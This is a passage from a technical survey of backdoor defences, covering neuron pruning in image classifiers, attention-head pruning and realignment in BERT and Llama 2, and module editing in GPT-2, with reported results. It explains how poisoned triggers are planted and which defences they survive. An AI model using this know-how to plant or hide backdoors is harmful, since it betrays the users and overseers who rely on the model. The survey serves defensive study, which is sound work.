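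Fine-Pruning did much worse in later tests with newer attacks and fewer clean images. It still became a standard baseline, and other researchers applied it to BERT-type transformers.

### Driving one neuron at a time

Artificial Brain Stimulation (*ABS*; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tests neurons by activating them instead of removing them. It runs a clean image through the network, varies one neuron's activation over a wide range while holding the rest of the layer fixed, and records the output for every class. In the paper's illustration, raising a neuron's activation from its clean-image value of 20 to about 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, above the score for the correct class. A neuron is a candidate backdoor neuron if varying its activation makes the same class score highest on images of every other class.

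To rank a neuron, ABS takes the smallest rise in each class's score across the images, then subtracts the second-largest of these values from the largest. This lowers the rank of ordinary neurons that raise the scores of several classes at once.

Some neurons unrelated to a backdoor still become candidates, because a neuron that represents a strong feature of one class can also push the output towards that class. ABS therefore searches for an image pattern that drives the candidate to the critical activation, and reports a backdoor only if pasting this pattern onto other images changes their predicted labels to the same class. In a test on 177 backdoored and 144 benign models, with one clean image per class, ABS detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings. It assumes that a single neuron is enough to raise the output for the target class, so it can miss a backdoor that needs several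 neurons together.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) perturb all the neurons at once. Their method, ANP, relies on the observation that small, carefully chosen changes to a backdoored network's weights can produce the backdoor behaviour on clean images.

A neuron with weights w and bias b normally outputs σ(w·h + b), where h is the output of the previous layer and σ is the activation function. Wu and Wang rescale its weights and its bias separately:

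σ((1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b)

Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, and both must lie between −ε and ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, so ε = 0.4 allows changes of up to 40%. An optimiser then searches for the values that make the network's loss L on clean images as large as possible:

max over δ, ξ in [−ε, ε] of L((1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b)

Wu and Wang ran this search on three copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. One copy was benign, and the other two had backdoors with class 0 as the target. All three were tested on images without a trigger. At every budget, the backdoored copies made more errors than the benign one, and most of their errors were images assigned to class 0. The benign copy's errors went to other classes, such as class 3.

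Their explanation relies on backdoor neurons that are dormant on clean images. In an invented example, such a neuron has w·h = 1.0 on a clean image and a bias of −1.1, so the sum is −0.1 and ReLU outputs zero. With a budget of 0.4, the optimiser can raise w·h to 1.4 and shrink the bias to −0.66. The neuron then outputs 0.74 and pushes the prediction towards the target class, roughly as it would if the trigger were present.

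To choose which neurons to prune, ANP gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All the masks start at 1, and the method adjusts them to minimise

α L(mw, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b)

The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation within the budget. With ε = 0.4, the perturbation can multiply a neuron's weights by at most 1.4 when its mask is 1 and by at most 0.4 when its mask is 0. The optimisation therefore lowers the masks of neurons that do great damage when perturbed, unless those neurons are important for classifying clean images. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, which puts most of the emphasis on the second term.

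Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of clean images, the program picks random perturbations, moves them one step in the direction that increases the loss, clips them to the budget, and updates the masks to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, it prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restores the rest to full strength. Pruning removes a neuron's weights but leaves its bias, which limits the harm to clean accuracy.

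Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The rescaling would cancel a change in the weights that feed it, so in these networks ANP perturbs and masks the learned scale and shift instead.

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn. Wu and Wang could therefore use 500 clean images, which is 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They report the following percentages, averaged over five runs.

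| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after ANP | ASR before | ASR after ANP | ASR after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed pattern) | 93.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Blend (pattern mixed into the image) | 94.8 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 65.4 |
| Input-aware (trigger varies by image), one target class | 93.9 | 92.6 | 98.5 | 0.9 | 20.7 |
| Input-aware, several target classes | 94.1 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 0.9 | 32.4 |
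| Clean-label (poisoned images keep correct labels) | 93.8 | 92.7 | 99.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

ANP lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on average, without fine-tuning. Its advantage over Fine-Pruning probably comes partly from being able to prune anywhere in the network, since Fine-Pruning pruned only the last convolutional layer.

Without the perturbation, when Wu and Wang optimised the masks for clean accuracy alone, no mask came close to zero and the attack success rate stayed high. They could still disable the backdoor by pruning more than 5% of neurons in order of their mask values, but this also removed neurons that the clean task needed, and accuracy fell.

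A defender cannot tune these settings by watching the ASR, because measuring it requires the trigger. Wu and Wang suggest tuning them on a known attack instead. They found that mask thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 worked for four architectures. Pruning a fixed percentage of neurons was less reliable. ResNet-18's ASR fell only after about 5% of its neurons were pruned, while the smaller MobileNet-V2 lost much of its accuracy beyond that percentage.

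"Sensitivity" means something different in ANP than in scores based on triggered prompts. ANP measures how much a bounded change to a neuron's weights harms performance on clean inputs, without measuring the neuron's response to a trigger. A neuron could be sensitive in one sense but not the other. The errors in favour of class 0 suggest that the two kinds of sensitivity overlap, but the perturbation changes all the neurons together, so those errors do not establish the role of any one neuron.

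Wu and Wang's experiments contain evidence of false positives. With ε = 0.4 and the Blend attack, ANP pruned 233 neurons using one optimisation step per round, leaving an ASR of 0.5%. With ten steps, it found stronger perturbations and pruned 296 neurons, but the ASR was 31.3%. They explain that a strong perturbation makes too many neurons sensitive, so the method can no longer pick out those that carry the backdoor. With a smaller budget of ε = 0.1, going from one step to ten instead reduced the ASR from 65.2% to 0.9%.

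The location of the pruned neurons also mattered. In a four-layer network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second layer reduced the ASR to 0.4%, with clean accuracy at 99.0%. Removing 150 from the fully connected layer left the ASR at 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.5%.

### Neurons with two-peaked distributions

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) define a backdoor neuron causally, as a unit whose removal by zero-ablation reduces the network's errors on triggered images by more than a set amount. This test requires the trigger, so for defenders who don't have it, they look for a statistical trace that such neurons leave.

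The trace is in the pre-activation, the value a neuron computes before ReLU cuts off the negative part. Across many images, an ordinary neuron's pre-activations form a single bell curve, and adding the trigger hardly moves it. A backdoor neuron has one bell curve for clean images and another, in a different place, for triggered ones. In a training set where a share ρ of the images is poisoned, its values follow the mixture

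(1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where N is the normal distribution, μ and σ² are the mean and variance on clean images, and the symbols with hats are those on triggered images.

Zheng and colleagues derive two selection rules from this. The first is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but does not know which images are poisoned. The defender rescales each neuron's values to a variance of 1 and computes their differential entropy, −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a distribution with two separate peaks has lower entropy. The defender then prunes any neuron whose entropy is more than three standard deviations below the average for its layer.

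The second rule needs only the model and some clean images. Batch normalisation stores the mean and variance that each neuron had during training, when poisoned images were part of the data. The defender measures the same quantities on clean images and calculates the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − ½

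Here μ and σ come from the clean images, and μ̃ and σ̃ are the stored values. This time the rule prunes neurons more than three standard deviations above their layer's average.

A hypothetical neuron illustrates both rules. Suppose its values average 0 on clean images and 6 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case, and 10% of the training images are poisoned. After rescaling, its entropy is about 1.02, compared with 1.42 for a normal distribution. Its stored mean is 0.6 and its stored variance is 4.24, which gives a divergence of about 0.38, while an ordinary neuron's divergence would be close to zero.

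On seven attacks against CIFAR-10 models, the entropy rule reduced the ASR from at least 93.9% to between 0.6% and 8.9%, and the stored-statistics rule reduced it to between 0.6% and 7.0%. Both lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The stored-statistics rule took 0.39 seconds, compared with 25.7 for ANP, and ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset, both rules did worse against an attack that uses natural-looking reflections as its trigger, leaving an ASR of 17% and 24%.

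ANP failed on one of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, a BadNets variant that changes each class into the next, and left an ASR of 86%. The lack of a single target class for the network to collapse into may be part of the reason, but it cannot be all of it, because ANP repaired a similar multi-target attack in Wu and Wang's experiments.

The same comparison included an older method by Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2020). They had found that a backdoor especially distorts the largest value in a neuron's activation map, and proposed pruning neurons by that value. After pruning, the ASR was still at least 88% on six of the seven attacks. A backdoor can therefore cause unusual activations that are a poor guide to which neurons to prune.

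Zheng and colleagues say that their rules work only if the two-peaked neurons also cause the backdoor behaviour. The low ASRs support this assumption for attacks that poison the training data. Zheng and colleagues did not test attacks that edit the weights directly, which need not change the stored statistics. The second rule also has no direct equivalent in most transformers, because their normalisation layers compute the mean and variance for each input and store neither.

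### Neurons with unexpectedly large weights

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look at the size of a neuron's weights. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do not help reduce the loss, so a filter with large weights should be helping to reduce it. If removing that filter barely changes how the network classifies clean images, its weights may be serving the backdoor.

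They checked this using the known trigger, removing filters and recording how the loss changed on clean and triggered images. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to the clean task. However, many filters contributed to both tasks. Removing one of these hybrid filters weakens the backdoor but also worsens performance on clean images, so a neuron can help cause the backdoor behavior and still be a bad choice for pruning.

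The method, MNP, needs only clean images and combines three optimisations:

- Weight penalty: Each filter has a mask between 0 and 1, and the optimiser minimises the clean loss plus a penalty proportional to mask times weight size. A large filter keeps its mask only if clean accuracy depends on it.
- Clean suppression: Some attacks produce backdoor filters with small weights, which look like unused ones. Before applying the penalty, MNP therefore trains a copy of the model to do badly on clean images while shrinking its weights. The weights that serve the clean task shrink fastest, so the backdoor filters stand out.
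- Clean preservation: On the original model, a second set of masks rises from 1 towards 2 for the filters that matter most to clean accuracy. This protects important hybrid filters.

MNP adds the two sets of masks and prunes the 30 filters with the lowest totals, compared with the 233 that ANP removed from a network of the same design. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, MNP used 500 clean images and reduced the mean ASR from over 99% to 4.0%, compared with 14.3% for ANP and 60.2% for Fine-Pruning. Clean accuracy fell by about 0.7 points on average, based on the results for individual attacks. The paper reports 2.19 points, based on a miscalculated average. Two attacks designed to be hard to remove still had ASRs of 20.4% and 9.7% after pruning.

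These rankings need some caution because each new method performed best in its inventors' own experiments, and the attacks and settings varied between experiments. After pruning with ANP, the Blend attack's ASR was 0.5% in Wu and Wang's tests, 0.9% in Li, Jiang and Yi's, and 5.0% in Zheng and colleagues'.

MNP was also weaker when the attacker poisoned fewer images. With 5,000 poisoned images, it reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.5% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With 250, it left an ASR of 10.4%, and clean accuracy dropped from 92.4% to 85.8%. In the version of the attack that changes each class into the next, the ASR was still 44.4%. Li, Jiang and Yi think backdoor neurons are hard to distinguish from clean ones when few images are poisoned. Language-model backdoors can work when the poisoned share of the training data is far smaller than in any of these attacks.

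## BERT-type models: pruning neurons and attention heads

BERT is a transformer from Google that classifies text instead of writing it. It reads the whole text at once and produces a vector for each token. A small classifier then predicts the label from the final vector of an extra token added at the start of the text. Users usually download a pretrained copy and fine-tune it on their own labelled texts, so an attacker who publishes a poisoned copy needs a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. The user has clean text but doesn't know the trigger, which is the situation Fine-Pruning assumes.

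### Dormant neurons in BERT

In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor that has no target label. They trained a copy of BERT to output one fixed vector, such as all ones, for the classification token of any text containing a trigger. They trained its outputs for clean text, and for the other tokens of triggered text, to match those of an untouched BERT. After a user fine-tunes the model for any task, the classifier receives nearly the same vector for every triggered text, so it gives them all the same label.

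They then tested Fine-Pruning on the backdoored model, ranking neurons by their activation after GELU, BERT's activation function, on clean text. They counted how many times an attacker had to insert a trigger to change the predicted label, rather than measuring the ASR. Pruning 30% of the neurons reduced clean accuracy from 98.35% to 89.45%, but most triggers needed no more insertions than before. Pruning 50% reduced accuracy to 65%, and the triggers "serendipity" and "Descartes" still worked.

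A defender who stopped pruning at a 4% loss of accuracy, as in the original image experiments, would have stopped before most of the triggers weakened. In those experiments, pruning could remove most of a layer's neurons within that limit. Both parts of the dormant-neuron assumption failed here. Removing the least active neurons lowered accuracy, so they were not spare, and most of the triggers did not depend on them. One possible reason is that average activation is a poor measure of usefulness in a language model. A neuron that is nearly inactive on most texts but strongly active on a few has a low average, and the model may need it for those few.

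Shen and colleagues also argue that their backdoor would evade methods such as ABS, which stimulates one neuron at a time. Because their attack sets a whole hidden vector, they expect no single neuron to affect the result much. This is plausible, since a classifier can read the label from many of the vector's coordinates and disturbing one leaves the rest intact. But they did not run ABS, and a small group of neurons could still work together to produce the effect. Ranking neurons by their response to the trigger might have found such a group, but the pruning test ranked them only by their activity on clean text.

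Fine-Pruning did better against backdoors that tie a trigger to a label. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline on BERT and capped the loss of clean accuracy at 4%. For a rare-word trigger, the ASR fell from 99.7% to 26.4%, while accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The two results are hard to compare because the attacks and measures differ. Shen and colleagues also don't describe any fine-tuning after pruning, and fine-tuning accounted for much of the defense's effect in some of the image experiments.

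### Triggers that draw attention

Shen and colleagues traced their own backdoor to BERT's transformer layers. When they replaced the backdoored model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) with clean ones, triggered texts still produced the attacker's vector. The vector no longer appeared when they replaced the transformer layers instead.

They looked at attention within those layers. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to all the tokens in the text. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each position. In one example, the trigger was "uw", which BERT splits into "u" and "w". From the seventh layer to the twelfth, the classification token's weight on "u" was large in the backdoored model and very small in a clean one. Yet inserting "u" alone never activated the backdoor, however often they repeated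 it. In the first three layers, "u" attended to "w", so the early layers apparently combine the two pieces and the later layers read the result from the position of "u".

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, measured how often attention heads shift their focus to a backdoor trigger. They call a head focused if, in enough texts, more than a set share of the tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token. They then inserted the trigger and checked whether the focus moved to it, a shift they call attention focus drifting. They sorted the heads by what they focused on in clean text: words with strong sentiment, separators such as full stops and BERT's boundary tokens, or anything else.

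Across four sets of reviews, 80% to 93% of backdoored models had at least one separator head that drifted, compared with at most 1% of clean models. For heads focused on sentiment words, the figures were 74% to 82% for backdoored models and 5% to 16% for clean ones. The third group was less distinctive, because 12% to 28% of clean models also had a head that drifted. On IMDB film reviews, the average backdoored model had 47 separator heads, 14 of which drifted, and seven sentiment heads, five of which drifted. All the separator heads that drifted were in the last few layers.

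Drifting heads are good for detecting a backdoor, but they do not necessarily cause the backdoored behaviour. Lyu and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the attention weights and found that the connections to the trigger dominated the prediction. They also found that pruning the drifting heads weakens the backdoor if the defender knows the trigger, as cited by Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024) in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, instead trained chosen heads to concentrate on the trigger, which raised the success of ten existing attacks at almost every poisoning rate. Concentrated attention therefore seems to help cause the behaviour, at least when the trigger is a word or phrase that a head can focus on.

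### PURE: choosing heads from clean text

Zhao and colleagues wanted to find the heads whose attention drifts to a trigger without having the trigger itself. They poisoned a BERT model with four rare words, including "bb", and examined its 144 heads. In five of the twelve heads in the last layer, "bb" received more than 90% of the classification token's attention. Some of the heads that concentrated on the trigger spread their attention almost evenly on clean text, which makes them the counterpart of dormant neurons.

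They measure the spread by the variance of the classification token's attention weights. For a text of n tokens with weights a₁ to aₙ,

Var = Σ (aⱼ − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

With four tokens, equal attention weights of 0.25 have a variance of 0, and putting all the weight on one token gives the maximum variance, 0.25. The poisoned model was tested with 256 tokens, so the maximum was about 0.0039. One head's variance was below 0.0005 on clean text and above 0.0035 on triggered text.

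Their defence, PURE, has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean data, then prune the heads with the lowest variance on clean text, one at a time, until accuracy falls below 85%.
2. Remove the same heads from the original download and fine-tune it again, with a penalty on concentrated attention in the remaining heads.

The penalty is the length of the vector of attention weights, √(Σ aⱼ²). In the four-token example, it is 0.5 for equal weights and 1 if one token has all the weight. The penalty is needed because some heads focus on a word in clean text and switch to the trigger when it appears. One such head in the poisoned model put most of its weight on "bad" in a negative review and on "bb" when the trigger was present. The variance rule keeps a head like this, and may also keep many of the separator heads that Lyu and colleagues found, if those heads put most of their weight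 on one separator.

Zhao and colleagues measured the label flip rate, the share of triggered negative reviews that the model classifies as positive. In a two-class task this is the ASR, but it includes mistakes the trigger didn't cause. The table shows the rate in percent for BERT when the attacker and the user train on the same reviews. RIPPLe and LWP are rare-word attacks designed to survive fine-tuning, and LWP trains the backdoor into every layer. HiddenKiller paraphrases the text into a fixed sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible.

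| Attack | Trigger | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Penalty only | Both (PURE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | rare word | 100.0 | 46.5 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
| RIPPLe | rare word | 100.0 | 25.7 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| LWP | rare word | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 |
| HiddenKiller | syntactic | 41.7 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 34.5 |
| StyleBkd | stylistic | 35.4 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 29.5 |

PURE works well against the first two rare-word attacks, leaving flip rates of 10% to 15%. Clean accuracy was about 91%, so these rates are not far above what ordinary mistakes would produce. But the penalty achieved almost all of the reduction without removing any heads, which supports the idea that the backdoor works through concentrated attention but gives little support to the variance ranking. Pruning alone was also erratic. When the attacker had used IMDB reviews and the user had a different dataset, pruning left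 an average flip rate of 34.9% for BadNets, with a standard deviation of 35 points over five runs. The ranking apparently identified the important heads in some runs but not in others.

Pruning was more useful against LWP. In the same test with different review sets, pruning alone reduced LWP's flip rate from 98.3% to 21.1%, the penalty alone reduced it to 83.6%, and the two together reduced it to 14.6%. Neither stage was enough if the attacker had the user's own dataset.

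Independent results for PURE are weaker. In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) measured an ASR of 29.2% after PURE for BadNets on BERT with the same review set. For RIPPLe on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they measured 98.5%, while Zhao and colleagues had reported 12.4%. The two experiments used opposite target labels, which could explain some of the difference, but a gap this large suggests that PURE depends heavily on the details of the attack or the settings.

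### Other criteria for choosing heads

Against syntactic and stylistic triggers, PURE improved little on ordinary fine-tuning. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested whether other rankings would do better against these two types. They used BERT, the same film reviews and the same attacks, and none of their criteria requires the trigger or a clean reference model:

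- Gradient: prune the heads whose key weights (the weights that determine which tokens the head attends to) have the smallest loss gradients on clean data.
- Gradient with sparsity: do the same, but add a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning.
- Layer-wise variance: prune the heads with the lowest variance in each layer, from 20% of the heads in early layers to 80% in the deepest.
- Random ensemble: remove heads at random to make several pruned models.
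- Reinforcement learning: usually prune the head with the lowest variance, but sometimes pick one at random, and stop when accuracy falls too far.
- Bayesian: run the model repeatedly with random parts switched off, and prune the heads whose behaviour varies least.

The table gives label flip rates and clean accuracy in percent. The last three rows are baselines.

| Method | Syntactic: flip rate | Syntactic: accuracy | Stylistic: flip rate | Stylistic: accuracy |
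|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 31.7 | 91.6 | 30.3 | 91.3 |
| Gradient with sparsity | 33.6 | 92.7 | 31.6 | 91.0 |
| Layer-wise variance | 37.4 | 92.6 | 33.0 | 92.5 |
| Random ensemble | 37.5 | 92.4 | 32.3 | 92.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5 | 92.7 | 28.1 | 92.8 |
| Bayesian | 37.4 | 92.6 | 29.5 | 92.6 |
| PURE | 34.5 | 91.6 | 29.5 | 91.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7 | 91.9 | 35.4 | 92.3 |
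| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 33.4 | 91.5 | 28.2 | 91.3 |

Gradient pruning was best against the syntactic trigger and reinforcement learning against the stylistic one. The random ensemble is the most informative comparison because it does not use a score to choose heads. Against the syntactic trigger, only gradient pruning was clearly better than random removal, by about six points, while layer-wise variance and Bayesian pruning were no better. Against the stylistic trigger, simply raising the learning rate did as well as the best pruning method, although its accuracy was 1.5 points lower. The baseline figures match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal place, so Chapagain and colleagues probably copied them. Small differences between the upper and lower parts of the table therefore mean little.

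The exact flip rate for a model with no backdoor is also unknown, but Zhao and colleagues found that it is fairly high on these two attacks because the automatic paraphrasing loses some of the original meaning. A negative review that no longer sounds negative may count as a successful attack even if no backdoor is left. The flip rates in the table range only from 28% to 38% across the pruning methods, which could mean that all of them remove most of the backdoor or that none of them do.

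### Realigning heads instead of removing them

Jin and colleagues think PURE is weaker on these triggers because a sentence structure has no single token for attention to concentrate on. They looked instead for heads becoming more alike when the trigger is present. They backdoored Meta's chat model Llama 2 and compared every pair of heads by the cosine similarity of their attention weights, which is 1 if the two patterns are proportional. With a syntactic trigger, the top 1% of pairs had a similarity above 0.97, compared with 0.89 on clean text. With a rare-word trigger, this threshold rose from 0.91 on clean text to 0.99.

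Many heads are alike for harmless reasons, so the score for each head also includes its influence on the output:

S = 1 − [0.7 × (highest similarity to any other head) + 0.3 × (gradient score / highest gradient score of any head)]

The gradient score is the absolute value of the head's output times the loss gradient, a version of the estimate that Molchanov and colleagues used for pruning. A head is suspicious if S is below 0.3 and safe if S is above 0.7. For example, a head with a similarity of 0.98 and a relative gradient score of 0.4 has an S of 0.19 and is suspicious. If those values are 0.3 and 0.1 instead, S is 0.76 and the head is safe.

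Chapagain and colleagues prune the heads with the smallest gradients on clean text, whereas Jin and colleagues suspect heads with large gradients on triggered text. The two approaches are compatible because they measure gradients on different inputs.

The method then trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe heads, which stay fixed. A final round of fine-tuning on clean text restores accuracy. In this round, the suspicious heads have a learning rate 40 times lower than the safe heads, so that the suspicious heads don't relearn the backdoor. The table gives the ASR in percent for BERT on film reviews.

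| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Fine-Pruning | PURE | Realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | rare word | 99.7 | 26.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| NWS | synonyms | 90.2 | 25.3 | 20.2 | 15.5 |
| Cbat | exclamatory sentence | 95.4 | 39.2 | 28.2 | 20.4 |
| HiddenKiller | syntactic | 94.2 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 15.7 |
| BGMAttack | rewriting by ChatGPT | 91.3 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 21.7 |

The advantage over PURE was largest for the syntactic trigger, as Jin and colleagues' explanation predicts. Changes in clean accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.6. They did not test the Bible-style attack. Their closest test of a stylistic trigger used ChatGPT's rewriting, where realignment helped least. The method also worked on text generation. In Llama 2, it reduced the ASR from 96.6% to 11.4% for a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests after "Current year: 2024".

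Testing the two steps separately gives some evidence about what the suspicious heads do. For the syntactic trigger on BERT, realignment alone reduced the ASR to 15.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 81.1%. Fine-tuning alone preserved accuracy but left the ASR at 67.3%. The suspicious heads therefore help cause the backdoor behaviour and also do useful work on clean text, like the hybrid filters in image classifiers. This favours correcting heads over deleting them. However, Jin and colleagues did not try realigning randomly chosen heads, so it isn't clear how much of the repair depends on the score and how much would come from disturbing any large group of heads.

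The comparison with PURE is also uneven because PURE needs only clean text, while realignment calculates its scores on an input that activates the backdoor. In the deployment that Jin and colleagues describe, the system monitors incoming texts and starts the repair when the heads become unusually similar. The defender doesn't need to know which part of the text is the trigger, but an attacker has to use the trigger before the repair can begin.

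### Scoring tokens instead of units

Das and colleagues also work with suspicious inputs, but they leave the model's weights unchanged. Their method, X-GRAAD, scores the tokens of each incoming text:

score = (attention received by the token − average for the text) × (gradient at the token / average for the text)

The attention term averages over all heads in all layers, and the gradient term measures how strongly the predicted label depends on the token's embedding. If the highest-scoring token in a text exceeds a threshold, the program changes one or two characters of that token (for example, "tq" to "tqx") and classifies the altered text. For BERT, the threshold is the score that 95% of clean texts stay below.

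On BERT, the ASR fell to 0.0% for all three attacks on all three datasets. A rate of exactly zero is surprising, because a model with 92% accuracy should mistakenly assign a few texts to the target class. On DistilBERT, the method reduced the ASR of a word-substitution attack to 2.7%, compared with 72.8% for PURE. The method did worst against the same attack on ALBERT, another BERT variant, where the ASR was 20.1% and clean accuracy was only 81.5%. All the triggers were words, so these results probably do not extend to syntactic and stylistic triggers, which have no single token to corrupt.

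A high token score locates the trigger in the text but does not identify the heads or neurons that respond to it. The backdoor stays in the model and will work again if someone runs the model without the filter. However, when averaged over many poisoned texts, token scores were highest for the actual triggers, such as "mn", "mb" and "tq". A defender could use these averages to recover the trigger words and then score heads and neurons with any of the methods that require a known trigger.

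## Editing modules and token embeddings to remove a trigger

After measuring where a backdoor acts, an engineer can delete the components involved or edit their weights so that they no longer pass on the trigger's effect. Researchers have tried such edits on modules, meaning a layer's whole MLP or attention block, and on the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

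### Which modules carry the backdoor in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, edited modules in small models of the GPT-2 family, which was then four years old. The larger one, GPT-2 Medium, has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. They fine-tuned it on passages from books and poisoned 3% of the passages by inserting the phrase "albert and james" near the start and replacing a later sentence with a highly toxic one. They also trained toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters on strings of words without grammar. In these strings, positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones, but the trigger, a positive word such as "love", is followed by negative words.

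The backdoor in GPT-2 Medium was weak. On average, a toxicity classifier gave the model's text a 0.29 probability of being toxic with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Lamparth and Reuel call the 0.29 an attack success rate (ASR), although it is not the share of attacks that succeeded. For the toy models, they measured the share of the ten highest-scoring next words that were negative. After a positive word and the trigger, this share was 0.35 in a model with two sentiments and 0.23 in a model that also had neutral words.

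They measured each module's part in the backdoor in four ways:

- Mean ablation: replace the module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger.
- Logit lens: multiply the module's output directly by the model's final matrix to see which words it favours.
- Patching: insert the module's output from a run on two positive words.
- Freezing: hold the module's weights fixed during the poisoned fine-tuning and see how strong the backdoor becomes.

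In the toy models, mean-ablating any of the three MLPs reduced the share of negative words to zero. Ablating the second layer's attention raised that share, and ablating the first layer's attention made the output incoherent. In the three-sentiment model, the logit lens at the trigger's position showed that the first MLP favoured only negative words and the third mostly negative ones. The second favoured only positive words, even though the behaviour depends on it. Patching was inconclusive because replacing any module removed nearly all the negative words. With the MLPs frozen, the models still learned a backdoor, but they needed 50% more training and produced 60% fewer negative words.

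The evidence from GPT-2 Medium is less clear. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the ASR from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the MLP in layer 5, 7 or 8, or anything after layer 8, made little difference. Ablating the first MLP lowered the ASR to zero, but the model no longer wrote coherent text. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the ASR to 0.12, barely below the ASR after ablating layer 3's alone.

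### Replacing a module with a low-rank matrix

Lamparth and Reuel then replaced MLPs with much simpler substitutes, a method they call principal component projection (PCP) ablation:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs, some of which contain the trigger, and collect the module's outputs.
2. Subtract the mean output and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the outputs vary most.
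3. Keep the first r directions, a₁ to aᵣ, each of length 1. For the MLPs, r was 1 or 2.
4. Replace the module with a matrix that turns an incoming vector h into Σ σᵢ (aᵢ·h) aᵢ.
5. Search for the scaling factors σᵢ that give the desired behaviour on the test inputs.

For example, with one direction a = (0.6, 0.8) and an input h = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so with σ = 1.5 the substitute outputs 3a, or (1.8, 2.4). Lowering σ weakens the output along a, and a negative σ reverses it. The substitute drops everything the original MLP did in other directions, so this edit is closer to deleting the MLP and adding a small patch than to repairing its weights. The defender doesn't need to know which words are the trigger, but does need inputs that contain it and a measure of the triggered behaviour for the search in step 5.

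In the two-sentiment toy model, a one-direction substitute for the first MLP reproduced the backdoor exactly, with the share of negative words again at 0.35. Lamparth and Reuel had searched for a factor that gave this value, but the same factor also produced the right behaviour on four other kinds of input. Reducing it to 60% removed the backdoor without changing the behaviour on those four, though general prediction got worse, with validation loss rising from 5.46 to 5.96. In the three-sentiment model, one choice of factors strengthened the backdoor but almost stopped negative words from following negative words, so the directions that carried the backdoor also carried ordinary sentiment. As a control, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the second layer's attention in the same way, and changing its factors by half barely affected the backdoor.

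On GPT-2 Medium they replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together, with two directions each.

| Treatment of the two MLPs | ASR | Toxicity without trigger | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| Mean ablation | 0.12 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| Substitutes scaled to restore the backdoor | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3.35 |
| Substitutes scaled to suppress it | 0.07 | 0.01 | 3.34 |

The substitutes restored about two fifths of what ablation had removed, so two directions per module capture only part of the mechanism. When scaled the other way, the substitutes suppressed the backdoor somewhat better than ablation did, at the same loss. A rise of 0.09 in the loss means that perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by about 9%. Lamparth and Reuel did not measure accuracy on any tasks.

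They also tried to build a backdoor into a clean GPT-2 Medium. The substitutes alone gave an ASR of 0.03, which rose to 0.06 when they also overwrote 40% of the trigger tokens' embedding weights with those of a swear word. This is a very weak backdoor, but it fits their view that the trigger's embedding and the early MLPs work together.

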